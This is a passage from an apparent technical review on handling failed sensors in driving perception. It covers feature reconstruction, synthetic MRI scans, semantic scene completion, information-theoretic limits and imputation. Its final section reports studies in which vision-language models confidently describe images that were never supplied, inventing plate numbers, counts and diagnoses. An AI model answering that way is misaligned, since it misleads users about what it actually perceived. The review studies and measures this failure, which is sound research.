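| M²-Occ on SurroundOcc, IoU | 27.7 | not reported | 29.8 |

Most of the improvement in the M-BEV and SafeMap rows requires no reconstruction when the car is on the road. If the same is true of M²-Occ, the extra quarter of a second improves IoU by less than one point. This is an extrapolation from two other tasks, and reconstruction may matter more for occupancy, where the model has to fill the whole volume. A version of SurroundOcc trained with hidden cameras would be easy to test, and it is the comparison a reader most needs.

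Added computation time is a weaker objection to the other two methods. Chen and colleagues report in one passage that M-BEV adds about 6 milliseconds and in another that it adds 0.6, and SafeMap slows MapTR only from 21.5 to 21.4 frames per second.

Both methods also slightly improved the original models when every camera was working. M-BEV's detector rose from 39.8 to 40.4 mAP with its reconstruction module switched off, and MapTR rose from 50.3 to 52.5. This is further evidence that a good part of these methods' benefit comes from better training.

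SafeMap's advantage shrinks as more cameras go missing, from 7.4 points with one missing to 2.0 with five, while M²-Occ's grows. This may be because their tasks differ. SafeMap has to place lane lines within 0.5 to 1.5 metres, and a typical street layout is not accurate enough for that. M²-Occ predicts occupancy, where filling in large areas of ground that are probably road helps the score much more.

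### Predicting from earlier frames

A neighbouring camera can't help if the whole camera system fails, and another modality can't help if everything stops at once. *ModalPatch* deals with such cases by keeping a memory of the last six frames of features from each sensor. When the cameras or the LiDAR deliver nothing, a transformer works out from the memory how the features are changing and adds that change to the most recent frame:

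predicted features now = features one frame ago + predicted change

If a car has been moving steadily to the left, for instance, the predicted change should shift its features a little further left. The training loss again compares the prediction with the true features.

A second step corrects the predicted camera features using the LiDAR features, and vice versa. A small network estimates the error of each prediction so that unreliable parts have less influence. Removing these estimates lowers the final score by only 1.0 to 1.4 points.

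The module plugs into existing detectors, whose weights stay frozen. This makes the experiment cleaner than those on missing cameras, since none of the gain can come from retraining the detector. In the test, each sensor dropped out at random and independently at every moment. At a drop rate of 50%, both are missing a quarter of the time. The table shows mAP:

| Detector | No drops | 10% dropped | 10%, with ModalPatch | 50% dropped | 50%, with ModalPatch |
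|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 59.7 | 62.7 | 35.5 | 46.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 60.7 | 63.4 | 27.7 | 31.4 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 60.5 | 68.0 | 27.2 | 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 62.9 | 68.7 | 27.9 | 44.1 |

These are large gains for a module that lowers the average speed only from 5.3 to 4.9 frames per second. For UniBEV at the 50% rate, prediction from the past accounts for 6.6 of the 10.8 points, and the exchange between sensors accounts for 4.3. UniBEV was already trained with dropout, so prediction can add to the gains from dropout, at least when the sensor was working a moment ago.

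One reason for caution is the choice of baseline. Three of the four detectors received zeros in place of the missing data, which is close to the worst possible filler for a detector that never trained on zeros. The module starts from the previous frame's features and predicts how they change, so the obvious comparison is a detector that reuses those features unchanged. The researchers didn't include one, so we can't tell how much the predicted change contributes.

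The other is the length of the outages. During a failure, ModalPatch stores its own predictions in the memory, so after six consecutive missing frames it has no real data left from that sensor and bases each prediction on earlier ones. Random dropping rarely produces outages this long. Even at the 50% rate, the chance that the last six frames were all missing is 1 in 64, and at 10% it is one in a million. The results support using ModalPatch for brief interruptions such as lost packets, but they are little evidence of how it would handle a camera that has died. No memory can contain a pedestrian who stepped into the road after the last real frame.

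The module also can't make up for a detector that performs poorly on the remaining sensor. When CMT had only cameras and half of their frames were dropped, the module raised its score from 0.02 to 0.17 mAP. Even with no frames dropped, this copy of CMT scored just 0.26 on cameras alone, compared with 37.8 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so it was probably never trained with the LiDAR hidden.

### Missing MRI scans

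Hospitals face a similar problem, and some of their studies have better controls. An MRI scanner can produce several kinds of image of the same brain, called sequences, each highlighting different tissue. One of the most useful for tumours requires an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent that makes tissue with leaky blood vessels stand out. Doctors use gadolinium cautiously in patients with kidney disease, so it would help to generate the contrast scan from the others.

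*Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images in glioma segmentation* (Gkotsis, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 335 patients with brain tumours, all of whom had a real contrast scan. The study built three generators: a neural field (which computes the brightness at each position in the image), a diffusion model, and a diffusion model that also receives the neural field's output. Each starts from three MR sequences taken without contrast.

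They then trained a separate network to outline the tumour from each of five sets of input: the three ordinary sequences alone, those plus the real contrast scan, and those plus the synthetic scan from each generator. They tested each network on the same kind of input it was trained on, so the network without a contrast scan was not tested on a gap it had never seen in training. Comparing it with a network given a synthetic scan therefore measures what the synthetic scan adds. M²-Occ lacks this comparison.

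The score is the Dice coefficient, twice the volume that two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes, so a perfect match scores 1. The contrast scan made little difference for the tumour as a whole, where the network scored at least about 97% as high with every kind of input as it did with a real contrast scan. For the part of the tumour that takes up the contrast agent, the network scored 0.434 without a contrast scan and 0.739 with the best synthetic one.

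That is a big improvement for an image computed entirely from the three sequences the other network already had. The likely reason is that the generator learned from real contrast scans, which show how strongly the tissue lit up at every point, while the outlining network learned only from finished outlines. As with the missing cameras, much of the benefit seems to come from training on the extra data.

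Gkotsis and colleagues still conclude that synthetic scans do not reproduce clinically relevant features consistently enough to replace real ones. Several of them work for the part of GE HealthCare that sells contrast agents, so the company has an interest in that conclusion. But other groups have found similar problems. In *Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI for Monitoring Response to Neoadjuvant Therapy*, tumour outlines from synthetic breast scans had an average Dice score of 0.57 against outlines from real scans before treatment, and captured only half of the tumour. The score fell to 0.40 early in treatment. Errors this large would hide many of the tumour changes that doctors monitor.

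*Towards Personalized Multi-Modal MRI Synthesis across Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) has more favourable results. Radiologists wrote reports on brain scans in which three, four or five of the six sequences were synthetic, and their findings closely matched those from real scans. With five synthetic sequences, the differences were mainly in the tumour's measurements, margins and contrast uptake. The radiologists' conclusions about tumour grade also agreed almost perfectly with those from real scans. The exception was the easiest setting, with three real sequences, where they recognised 85.7% of the low-grade tumours. That equals six out of seven, so the sample may be very small.

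Radiologists can't be expected to catch a bad reconstruction by eye. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two experienced neuroradiologists looked at 150 images, half of them synthetic, and identified only 19.3% of the synthetic ones. They labelled most images as real whatever their origin. The images were convincing, but a convincing image can still be wrong. The synthetic breast scans in *Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI* included bright regions where the real scan had none, and some tumours that lit up only in part. In one patient, the real contrast scan showed dark areas inside the tumour, probably dead tissue, that were not clearly visible in the scan without contrast. The synthetic scan left them out.

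## Completing the three-dimensional scene

M²-Occ and similar methods estimate the features that a missing camera would have produced. Semantic scene completion instead predicts the labelled scene, including its hidden parts. Researchers developed it to deal with occlusion, but a failed sensor also leaves space unmeasured, so the same methods might be able to fill it.

### The task and its neighbours

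SemanticKITTI, the main outdoor benchmark, uses a box that extends 51.2 metres ahead of the car, 25.6 metres to either side and 6.4 metres in height. It divides this box into 256 × 256 × 32 voxels, about 2.1 million in all, each a 20-centimetre cube. The model has to label each voxel as empty or as one of 19 classes, such as road, car or person. It has little data to work with, because a single LiDAR sweep hits only about 1% of the voxels, according to *Generative Semantic Scene Completion* (Chen and Ge, 2026).

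The other 99% of voxels, which contain no LiDAR points, include both free and unknown space. A laser pulse that hits a wall 30 metres away shows that the path to the wall is free, while the space behind the wall remains unknown. Most LiDAR methods give the network only the voxels that contain points, so free and unknown space look the same. *SSC-Priors* (Martyniuk, Seele and colleagues, 2026) traced the path of each pulse, marked the voxels it crossed as empty and gave this to four existing networks as an extra input. The networks improved, though they gained more from class labels for the measured points.

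Depth completion is an easier task than scene completion. It fills the holes in a depth map so that every pixel has a distance to the first surface in its direction. *CARD* (2026), a driving dataset, merges many LiDAR scans to get dense distances, then deletes the points that are hidden from the viewpoint. Scene completion has to predict those hidden points.

Novel view synthesis produces an image of the scene from a position where there was no camera. The image has to look right, but the method doesn't have to determine which parts of space are occupied.

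Amodal perception infers the hidden part of a partly visible object, such as the legs of a pedestrian behind a car's bonnet. Scene completion also covers places where no part of any object is visible. The two overlap, and *Perception Beyond the Visible* calls occupancy "inherently amodal", since a voxel is full or empty whether or not it is visible. The paper also explains that training data is hard to get because people have to guess the outlines of things they can't see, which is subjective and expensive. One answer was AmodalSynthDrive, a simulated dataset in which the hidden shapes are known.

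### From one depth image to ordinary cameras

The task goes back to *Semantic Scene Completion from a Single Depth Image* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2016). Their network, SSCNet, used one depth image of a room to predict which voxels were occupied and what was in them. It did better than models that handled only one of the two problems, which makes sense because recognising a chair helps in guessing the shape of its far side, and the shape helps in recognising the chair. The researchers trained it on synthetic houses, where the contents of every hidden voxel are known.

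SemanticKITTI moved the task outdoors in 2019, and LiDAR methods dominated at first. MonoScene (2022) then completed scenes from a single colour image. It copies each image feature to the voxels along that pixel's line of sight, and the network uses context to infer where on that line the object is. VoxFormer (2023) first estimates depth, then gathers image features for the voxels where the depth map suggests a surface, and spreads that information to the rest of the grid.

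*VisHall3D* (Lu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports an IoU of 43.0 for the single-frame version of VoxFormer, compared with 34.2 for MonoScene, but the mIoU was only slightly higher, at 12.2 compared with 11.1.

### Where the labels for hidden space come from

The space behind a van can't be labeled from one scan, but the recording car usually drives on and scans that space a few seconds later. SemanticKITTI therefore merges a sequence of scans into each target grid, so a voxel hidden in the current scan still gets a label if a later scan reached it.

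Merging sweeps into one grid to make labels works for walls and parked cars, but a moving object appears in a different place in each sweep, so it becomes a long streak in the merged grid. Rist, Emmerichs and colleagues (2020) point out in *Semantic Scene Completion using Local Deep Implicit Functions on LiDAR Data* that a model could match these labels fully only by predicting where traffic will go next.

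Suppose a car five metres long drives at 10 metres per second and the scanner sees it for three seconds. The streak is 35 metres long. A model that correctly marks only the five metres the car occupies has an IoU of 5/35, or 14%.

Rist and colleagues avoided the streaks in their own data by keeping only the current scan of each moving object. They found that this barely changed the geometric score, because most of any scene is stationary, but expected it to change the class scores significantly. *SCPNet* (2023) instead used labels for individual objects to remove the streaks from its training data. The benchmark's test server still scored models against the original labels, and *Towards Learning to Complete Anything in Lidar* (2025) describes the official labels as still containing the streaks.

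Merging sweeps causes two less visible errors. First, some places stay hidden from every sweep, and *MotionSC* (2022) argues that without complete ground truth nobody can correctly measure how well a model completes a scene with moving objects. Second, the labels show each place as it was when the scanner saw it. If a pedestrian is standing behind a van but walks away before the recording car passes, the merged grid shows empty space there. A model trained on such grids probably learns to expect too few hidden pedestrians.

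The classes also differ greatly in frequency. Chen and Ge report that 26.7% of labelled points are vegetation and 0.0037% are motorcyclists, a ratio of about 7,000 to 1. Across classes, the SCPNet model's IoU correlates with the logarithm of class frequency (r = 0.80).

### VisHall3D, step by step

VisHall3D handles the space a camera can see separately from the space it can't. Lu and colleagues argue that a single network handling both at once mixes up their features and often produces visible and hidden regions that don't fit together.

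The method starts with a colour image and a depth map estimated by MobileStereoNet. This network is designed to compare the images of two cameras, so the word "monocular" in the paper's title is not quite accurate.

The program then projects the centre of every voxel into the image. If the centre lands outside the image, the voxel is out of view. If it lands inside, the program compares the voxel's own distance *d* with the estimated depth *D* at that pixel, and counts the voxel as visible if

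d < D + 3.5 metres

A voxel counts as occluded if it lies more than 3.5 metres beyond the estimated depth, and as visible otherwise. If the estimated depth is 20 metres, a voxel at 12 metres is visible free space, one at 22 metres still counts as visible, and one at 30 metres is occluded. The tolerance allows for errors in the depth map, and 3.5 metres gave the best results among the values tested. But a car is only about two metres wide, so "visible" includes the far side of the car and some of the space behind it.

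The first stage, VisFrontierNet, reconstructs the visible voxels. Older methods assigned each pixel to a single voxel, which leaves gaps at long range, where neighbouring pixels are far apart. VisFrontierNet instead gives every voxel a value that depends on its distance from the estimated surface:

value = 2 − 2σ(10 × distance)

σ is the logistic function. The value is 1 at the surface, about 0.24 one voxel away, and zero at one metre or more. The network combines these values with features from the image patch each voxel covers, then refines the result using a range of possible depths.

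The second stage, OcclusionMAE, is a masked autoencoder, a type of network that learns to restore missing parts of its input. It takes the first stage's labels for the visible voxels and outputs labels for the whole grid, including new ones for the visible voxels. During training, the program shifts some of the visible labels by up to three voxels towards or away from the camera, so that the network learns to handle the depth errors that occur in use. The shifts never introduce a class that wasn't already there.

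Tests on the validation scenes show how much each part adds:

| Version | IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one voxel per pixel | 42.1 | 14.6 |
| With distances to the surface | 46.4 | 15.1 |
| With the second stage as well | 46.4 | 16.0 |
| With refined features as well | 45.9 | 16.6 |
| With shifted labels in training (full method) | 46.1 | 17.1 |

Nearly all of the gain in geometry comes from using the visible surface better. The stage that fills in hidden space improves the labels but not the occupancy. These scores cover visible and hidden voxels together, so they can't show how much of the improvement in the labels is in the hidden part. (Work on amodal segmentation often does separate the two. *Training for X-Ray Vision* (2025), for example, also scores the hidden part of each object on its own, because the visible part is easy.)

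### Good at roads, bad at people

Scene completion is much more accurate for some classes than for others. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, the camera-based methods from 2023 and 2024 have an IoU of about 54 to 64 for road and about 1 to 3 for people. Their own method, VisHall3D, scores 64.6 for road and 2.3 for people.

Newer methods have not changed this. *Sparsity-Aware Voxel Attention and Foreground Modulation for 3D Semantic Scene Completion* (2026) describes VoxSAMNet, and *RayLift* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-camera method. The table also includes FoundationSSC, a two-camera method from *Unleashing Semantic and Geometric Priors for 3D Scene Completion* (2025). All the scores are for the benchmark's test set, whose labels the organisers keep private.

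| Method | IoU | mIoU | Road | Car | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoScene (2022) | 34.2 | 11.1 | 54.7 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| VoxFormer, single frame (2023) | 43.0 | 12.2 | 53.9 | 20.8 | 1.4 |
| CGFormer (2024) | 44.4 | 16.6 | 64.3 | 26.1 | 1.7 |
| VisHall3D (2025) | 46.5 | 17.5 | 64.6 | 26.7 | 2.3 |
| FoundationSSC (2025) | 48.1 | 19.3 | 65.7 | 28.2 | 2.8 |
| VoxSAMNet (2026) | 47.9 | 18.2 | 65.8 | 27.0 | 3.1 |
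| RayLift (2026) | 48.0 | 18.7 | 65.5 | 27.1 | 3.0 |

The RayLift paper reports the best overall result in its comparison, but it leaves out FoundationSSC, which has a higher mIoU, and SOAP, a 2025 method that uses several frames. SOAP reaches an mIoU of 19.1, with an IoU of 3.7 for people. Chen and Ge reach an mIoU of 38.8 from a single LiDAR sweep, about twice the best camera score here.

The IoU of 3 for people is low partly because the score penalizes the same position error more heavily for narrow objects. Suppose a model places everything two voxels (40 centimetres) too far to one side. A road 50 voxels wide would have an IoU of 48/52, or 92%, while a person three voxels wide would have an IoU of 1/5, or 20%. The streaks in the labels lower the score further for people who were walking, and the training data contains few people to learn from.

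The score also varies with the dataset. On SSCBench-KITTI-360, which has more than twice as many training samples, VisHall3D still scores only 8.7 for people, compared with 64.4 for road. A planner that relied on these grids alone would locate the road fairly well but the people on it very poorly.

### One answer or a plausible one

Most of these methods are forms of regression, in the sense that they produce a single best estimate for each input. Suppose a van hides a stretch of kerb with two parking spaces, and the model assigns a 45% probability to a car in only the first space, 45% to a car in only the second, and 10% to both being empty. Every voxel in both spaces is then more likely to be empty than full, so a model that picks the most likely label for each voxel outputs an empty kerb, despite the 90% probability that a car is there.

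Generative completion samples a whole scene from the range of plausible ones. In the same example, 45% of the samples would have a car in the first space, 45% would have one in the second, and 10% would have no car. Each sample makes sense as a scene but may have the car in the wrong place.

Chen and Ge used one method, discrete diffusion, to build both kinds of model. The generative version starts with every voxel's label undecided and determines the labels over 100 steps, guided by the LiDAR scan. The other version corrects the output of an existing network in a single step, with no randomness.

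The second version produced the score of 38.8. Chen and Ge explain that a single step minimises the average error but makes the result less realistic, which suits a benchmark that scores each voxel separately. So leaderboards favour averaged predictions over plausible scenes, and a high mIoU is a poor indicator of whether a generative model would be useful. Chen and Ge also acknowledge that none of their experiments isolates occlusion.

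#### Learning only from what a scanner saw

Generative models usually need complete scenes to learn from, and real scans are never complete. *Seen2Scene* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative model on incomplete scans of real rooms by ignoring the parts the scanner missed.

The method stores a room as a grid of voxels 1.1 centimetres on a side. Each voxel near a surface holds its distance to that surface. Voxels the depth camera saw as empty get one fixed value, and voxels it never saw get another. One network compresses the grid into a compact code. A second uses a technique called flow matching to learn to turn random noise into such codes. The training loss for both networks leaves out the unseen voxels, so neither network is corrected there.

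A model can learn to complete scenes from incomplete scans because the gaps differ from scan to scan. One scan shows the front of an office chair and another shows the back, and across many rooms the training data covers every side. If unseen space is not masked out during training, the model treats it as empty and learns, for instance, that the floor has a hole under every table.

To train the model for completion, the researchers delete some depth frames from an existing scan and have the model predict the fuller scan from what remains. M²-Occ learns in quite a similar way, with a camera hidden during training.

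On synthetic rooms, where the complete geometry is known, the distance between predicted and true surfaces was about 37% of the distance for the better of two older methods. Two runs on the same scan gave different completions, whereas the older methods always gave the same one. All the scenes were indoors and nothing in them moved, so frames taken at different times were consistent with each other, which often wouldn't be true on a street.

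#### Reusing data before generating any

*ORCA* (Jakubowska, Zięba and Spurek, 2026), a paper on novel view synthesis, starts from the observation that many gaps don't need new content. When a virtual camera moves away from the original viewpoint, thin cracks open along the edges of objects. Most of these cracks expose more of a background already in the reconstruction.

ORCA fills small or thin gaps with colours and depths copied from nearby pixels, giving priority to those farther from the camera so that the background extends behind the object and the object doesn't grow sideways. It uses an image generator only if a gap has at least 9,000 pixels and fills at least 45% of the rectangle around it, and the rectangle's shorter side is at least 64 pixels. It uses the generator at most twice per scene.

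On 99 photographs, ORCA scored 68.7 on a measure of image quality, compared with 61.6 for VistaDream, a method that relies more on generation. The higher score is evidence that ORCA's pictures look better, but not that the filled-in content matches the real scene, which nobody can check from a single photograph.

The principle applies to driving better than ORCA's thresholds do. A system that has lost a sensor should use whatever the other sensors and recent frames recorded before it generates anything. Under ORCA's thresholds, though, a dead camera clearly qualifies for generation. A 256 by 704 image, the size BEVFusion uses, has about 180,000 pixels, 20 times the minimum, and the missing region fills its bounding rectangle completely.

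### From a blocked view to a dead sensor

Scene completion may be worth trying when a sensor fails because the model already has to label space that the camera can't see. SemanticKITTI's grid is much wider than the camera's view near the car. If a camera covers 90 degrees, a quarter of the grid's floor lies outside its image, and the model still has to label that quarter. VisHall3D's out-of-view voxels are therefore much like the voxels in front of a failed camera, since no pixels correspond to either.

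When a blind area is always in the same place, the model learns what tends to be there. A dead sensor, however, opens a gap where the model has always had data. Training with some sensors hidden can help prepare the model for such gaps, but they are still harder to fill than the shadow behind an object.

A missing camera leaves a larger gap than an occluding object does. A van 2 metres wide and 10 metres away hides about 11 degrees of the view. A nuScenes car that loses its front camera has no image of the 40 degrees straight ahead, starting at the bumper.

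The gap left by a dead camera has sharp edges that have nothing to do with the scene. An edge can cut a cyclist in half, and in the middle of the gap there is no visible surface to extend. Part of an occluded region is easier to complete, because the space hidden by a van starts at the van, and much of what lies just behind the visible surface is the rest of the van.

The gap left by a failed camera also persists, because the blind area moves with the car. The area hidden behind a van comes into view within seconds as the car drives past, which is how the benchmark gets its labels.

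*Towards Temporal Fusion Beyond the Field of View* (Bae, Ha et al., 2025) comes closest to this problem. Its method fills the blind areas beside the car, which the front camera saw a moment earlier. It turns the pixels of the current and earlier frames into 3D points and moves the old points to account for how far the car has travelled. Because estimated depth gets worse with distance, it reduces the weight of old points that were far away when the camera saw them. It also doubles the density of the current frame's points in each direction so that the old points don't outweigh them. The model reaches an mIoU of 19.0 on SemanticKITTI, close to the best scores for camera-based methods.

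This works because the front camera still functions and the car is moving forward, so everything beside the car was recently in front of it. If the front camera fails, its old frames cover the road ahead only as far as the camera could see at that moment. At 50 km/h the car reaches the far end of a 51.2-metre grid in 3.7 seconds, and after that the old frames show nothing ahead of the car within the grid.

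## What the remaining sensors can and cannot reveal

Once the old frames run out, a car with a dead front camera has two things left to go on for the road ahead: the readings of its other sensors, and whatever its networks learned in training. Completion can only combine the two. This limits what any completion method can achieve, however large its network, and the limit follows from a short argument:

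1. A program computes the completed signal from the readings of the working sensors and a set of trained weights.
2. The weights date from before the car reached this street, so only the readings carry information about what is here now.
3. Processing the readings cannot increase the information they carry.
4. A system that uses the completed signal therefore cannot do better than the best possible system that uses the readings directly.

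### Why processing adds no information

If a child is standing in the dead camera's view where no working sensor covers, and casts no shadow or reflection that one could pick up, the readings are the same as if the street were empty. A deterministic program produces the same output from the same readings, so the completed scene cannot show whether the child is there. A generative program's output varies from run to run because it adds random numbers, but those numbers are unrelated to the child, so the program is as likely to draw a child when the street is empty as when one is there.

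The data processing inequality is the general version of this. Let Y be the scene, X the readings and Z the completed signal. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much the readings reduce uncertainty about the scene. Because Z depends on the scene only through X,

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching result for two-class classifiers. The lowest error rate possible from Z is never below the lowest possible from X. Using Z alongside X, as most completion methods do, doesn't lower the minimum either, because the two together carry exactly as much information about the scene as X alone.

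The result applies to the best possible predictor, which uses the true probability of every scene given every set of readings. No real network has these probabilities, so completion could still help in practice.

### What trained weights and earlier frames add

Trained weights contain a great deal of general knowledge about streets. A network trained on a thousand streets has learned that roads usually continue and that vans have a far side, so the roads it completes are often right. This knowledge cannot take the network past the best possible predictor given the same readings, which already accounts for how common each kind of scene is. Only the readings can show how a particular street differs from the average one.

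A completion network can add information that the detector lacks if the two were trained on different data, as probably happened with the synthetic contrast scans. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the extra information comes from the completion network's training data, which could in principle be used to train the detector directly.

The probabilities a network learns can also be wrong. The nuScenes recordings over-represent busy junctions, so a network trained on them would probably predict too many pedestrians on a quiet road. Training labels merged from later LiDAR sweeps probably lead to predictions of too few pedestrians behind vehicles.

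Earlier frames, however, are measurements of this street, so they belong in X with the current readings. The inequality then applies to the larger set, and ModalPatch's large gains from the last six frames are consistent with the inequality.

The value of an old frame depends on what might have moved. A wall will still be there, but a pedestrian walks at about 1.4 metres per second. If a frame from half a second ago shows an empty road, anyone walking on it now must be within 0.7 metres of a place the frame didn't show. After five seconds that distance is 7 metres, which is enough to cross two lanes.

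### When filling the gap still helps

The fourth step of the argument compares completion with an ideal predictor, but real networks fall short of that ideal because they learn from limited data. Turgeman and Tirer show that processing can help such networks, even though it adds no information.

Their example is a classifier that separates two groups of points, each scattered around its own centre. It estimates each centre from *N* training examples and assigns a new point to the nearer one. The processing step reduces the number of dimensions without moving the centres closer together, so it removes only noise. This doesn't help when training data is unlimited, but with any finite number of examples, split equally between the groups, it lowers the error because the classifier has fewer irrelevant numbers to estimate.

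Their formula shows how quickly the benefit fades. Suppose the points have 2,000 dimensions, the centres are three standard deviations apart, and the processing removes half the dimensions:

| Training examples per group | Error without processing | Error with processing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

A standard image classifier showed a similar pattern on noisy photographs. Removing the noise first reduced its errors, but the benefit shrank when the classifier was trained on many images.

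When a network receives input unlike anything in its training, processing can help simply by making that input more familiar. Turgeman and Tirer set this case aside because the benefit is obvious, but it is the usual situation when a sensor fails. If this is the main benefit of completion for a detector, it should mostly disappear once the detector has trained with sensors hidden. The experiments with M-BEV and SafeMap fit this prediction, since most of their improvement came from better training.

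### Almost any filling works if the predictor trains with it

Statisticians call filling gaps in data imputation. In *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) prove that the imputed values hardly need to be accurate for good prediction. With almost any smooth rule for filling gaps, a sufficiently flexible predictor trained on the filled data approaches the best possible predictions as the data grow. This holds whatever caused the gaps, including failures that depend on the scene, such as a camera blinded by fog.

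The reason is easiest to see with two measurements, *a* and *b*, where *b* is sometimes missing and the rule replaces it with 0. Every incomplete example then lies on the line *b* = 0, where complete examples almost never fall. The predictor can learn to treat points on that line differently from other points, so in effect it recognises the gap and ignores the filler. "Almost any" excludes rules that make different gaps look alike. If the rule replaces a missing *a* with *b* and a missing *b* with *a*, both kinds of incomplete example lie on the line *a* = *b*, and the predictor cannot tell which measurement was real.

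Josse, Prost and colleagues (2019) had already proved a narrower version in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, where the filler is a constant such as the average. In *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021) say that, with unlimited data, fillers for prediction should be as conspicuous as possible. This supports using learned tokens in modality dropout, whereas reconstruction networks are trained to make fillers inconspicuous.

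Two of the theorem's conditions matter for a car: unlimited data, and a predictor trained on the filled data. The first matters because the ideal predictor on filled data may have to change its output abruptly at the filled points, which is hard to learn from limited examples. The second matters because, as Le Morvan and colleagues show, even a perfect predictor for complete data is generally not optimal when each missing value is filled with the best guess on average.

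Suppose the correct output is *x*², and a missing *x* is equally likely to be −1 or +1. Filling in the average, 0, makes the predictor output 0, but the correct output is 1 in both cases. The error grows with the uncertainty about the missing value and with how sharply the predictor's output curves. A frozen detector has much the same problem when it receives features rebuilt with a squared-error loss, because that loss also pushes the rebuilt features toward the average. Le Morvan and colleagues recommend training the predictor together with the model that fills in missing values, which did best in their simulations.

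A later study by Le Morvan and Varoquaux, *Imputation for Prediction* (2024), measured how much predictions improve with better filling when data are limited. They deleted 20% or 50% of the entries at random from 19 tables of numerical data, then combined four ways of filling the gaps with three kinds of predictor. They scored both the filled values and the predictions by R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for. When the filled values improved, the predictions typically improved by a tenth as much or less. For XGBoost, the strongest predictor, switching from the worst filling method to the best raised the R² of the filled values by about 0.3 and that of the predictions by about 0.0075.

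Giving the predictor markers for the missing entries also helped, and made the quality of the filling matter less. This is surprising because the deletions were random, so the positions of the gaps carried no information about the answer. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that the markers let the predictor switch between rules for real and filled values. When they shuffled the markers to point to the wrong entries, predictions got worse or stayed the same.

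Random deletion from these tables leaves most of a row's other entries in place, whereas a failed camera removes a large block of related data at once. Still, the finding suggests that correctly flagging a failed sensor may be more useful than reconstructing its data more accurately.

### A pedestrian in the blind region

Suppose a car that relies only on cameras loses the front one. In similar situations, a pedestrian is in that camera's region 2% of the time. The neighbouring cameras cover a fifth of the region and show nobody. How likely is it that a pedestrian is in the region?

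Of 1,000 such moments, 20 have a pedestrian. If pedestrians are equally likely to be anywhere in the region, 4 of the 20 are in the part the neighbours cover. Assuming the neighbours never miss anyone, an empty view rules out those 4 moments. That leaves 996 moments, 16 of which have a pedestrian, so the probability falls only from 2% to 1.6%.

More generally, if the probability starts at *p* and the working cameras cover a share *c* of the region, an empty view reduces it to

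p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

On a nuScenes car, the neighbouring cameras cover 30 degrees of the front camera's 70-degree field of view, which gives a probability of about 1.2%. They would have to cover 95% of the region to bring it down to 0.1%.

An information-theoretic calculation leads to the same conclusion. The uncertainty about whether someone is there starts at 0.141 bits, and the neighbouring cameras remove 0.023 bits of it on average, about a sixth. If the covered fifth is the only evidence, no completion network can remove more than that on average.

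The most likely completion is an empty road, which is correct in 980 of the 996 moments, or about 98%. An overall accuracy score would make this completion look excellent, even though it misses the pedestrian in the other 16. This fits M²-Occ's results, in which completion recovered the road but the pedestrian score fell. A generative model that reproduced these probabilities exactly would include a pedestrian in about 16 of every 1,000 samples, whether or not one was there.

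The remaining cameras can also provide indirect evidence. Suppose a side camera shows that the cars in the next lane have stopped, which happens 50% of the time when someone is in the blind region and 5% of the time when nobody is. This multiplies the odds that someone is there by ten, raising the probability from 1.6% to about 14%. The most likely completion is still an empty road, so a system that passes on only the completed scene discards this evidence, and a planner that might have slowed down at 14% doesn't receive that probability.

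If the neighbouring cameras fail too, *c* is zero and the formula returns the original 2%. The estimate then comes entirely from training.

### Describing an image that was never there

Vision-language models answer written questions about images. Even when such a model has no image, the question provides some information. If someone asks about a fracture in a chest X-ray, the X-ray probably shows one.

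*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions in 20 categories such as medical scans, number plates and satellite pictures. Each question refers to an image, but the researchers attached none and gave no hint that it was missing. Another model, GPT-5, then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The researchers counted responses that did neither as mirages.

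The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced them 90% to 100% of the time. All of these models now have successors, so the rates may be out of date.

The models invented specific details. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what language a newspaper was in, it answered Spanish, and on a lower reasoning setting it answered Chinese. Consumer chat apps produced fewer mirages than the interfaces programmers use, but stating that the message had one attachment brought the rates back up. A failed upload could create the same situation.

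Mirages can also score well. On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average after the researchers removed the images. The team also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Models can evidently answer many of the questions from the text alone, so a good score is weak evidence that a model used the image.

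Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) connect this to information theory in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They show that the best model that ignores the image has a training loss only slightly worse than the best model that uses it, and that the difference is exactly the information the image adds once the question is known. If the questions give away the answers, that difference is small and training does little to make a model use the image.

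Ordinary training also never shows the model a missing image, so it doesn't determine how the model should respond to one. Ahmed and colleagues propose that the model behaves as if it had filled in the most likely image for the question, much as a completion network fills a blind region with an empty road. This is an assumption in their proof, and it needs qualifying because the most likely image in the training data may not be the most likely in the world. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose absent medical images, 200 times for each of five types, diseases outnumbered normal results, and heart attacks and melanomas were among the most common diagnoses. Ahmed and colleagues explain that images tend to be included in training data because they show something noteworthy.

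It is unclear whether a model forms something like an image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the wording alone and one in which it builds false visual content internally. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open models to recognise mirage-like answers. Using activations recorded with the image present, a classifier was right 57% to 75% of the time on matched questions, where guessing would give 50%.

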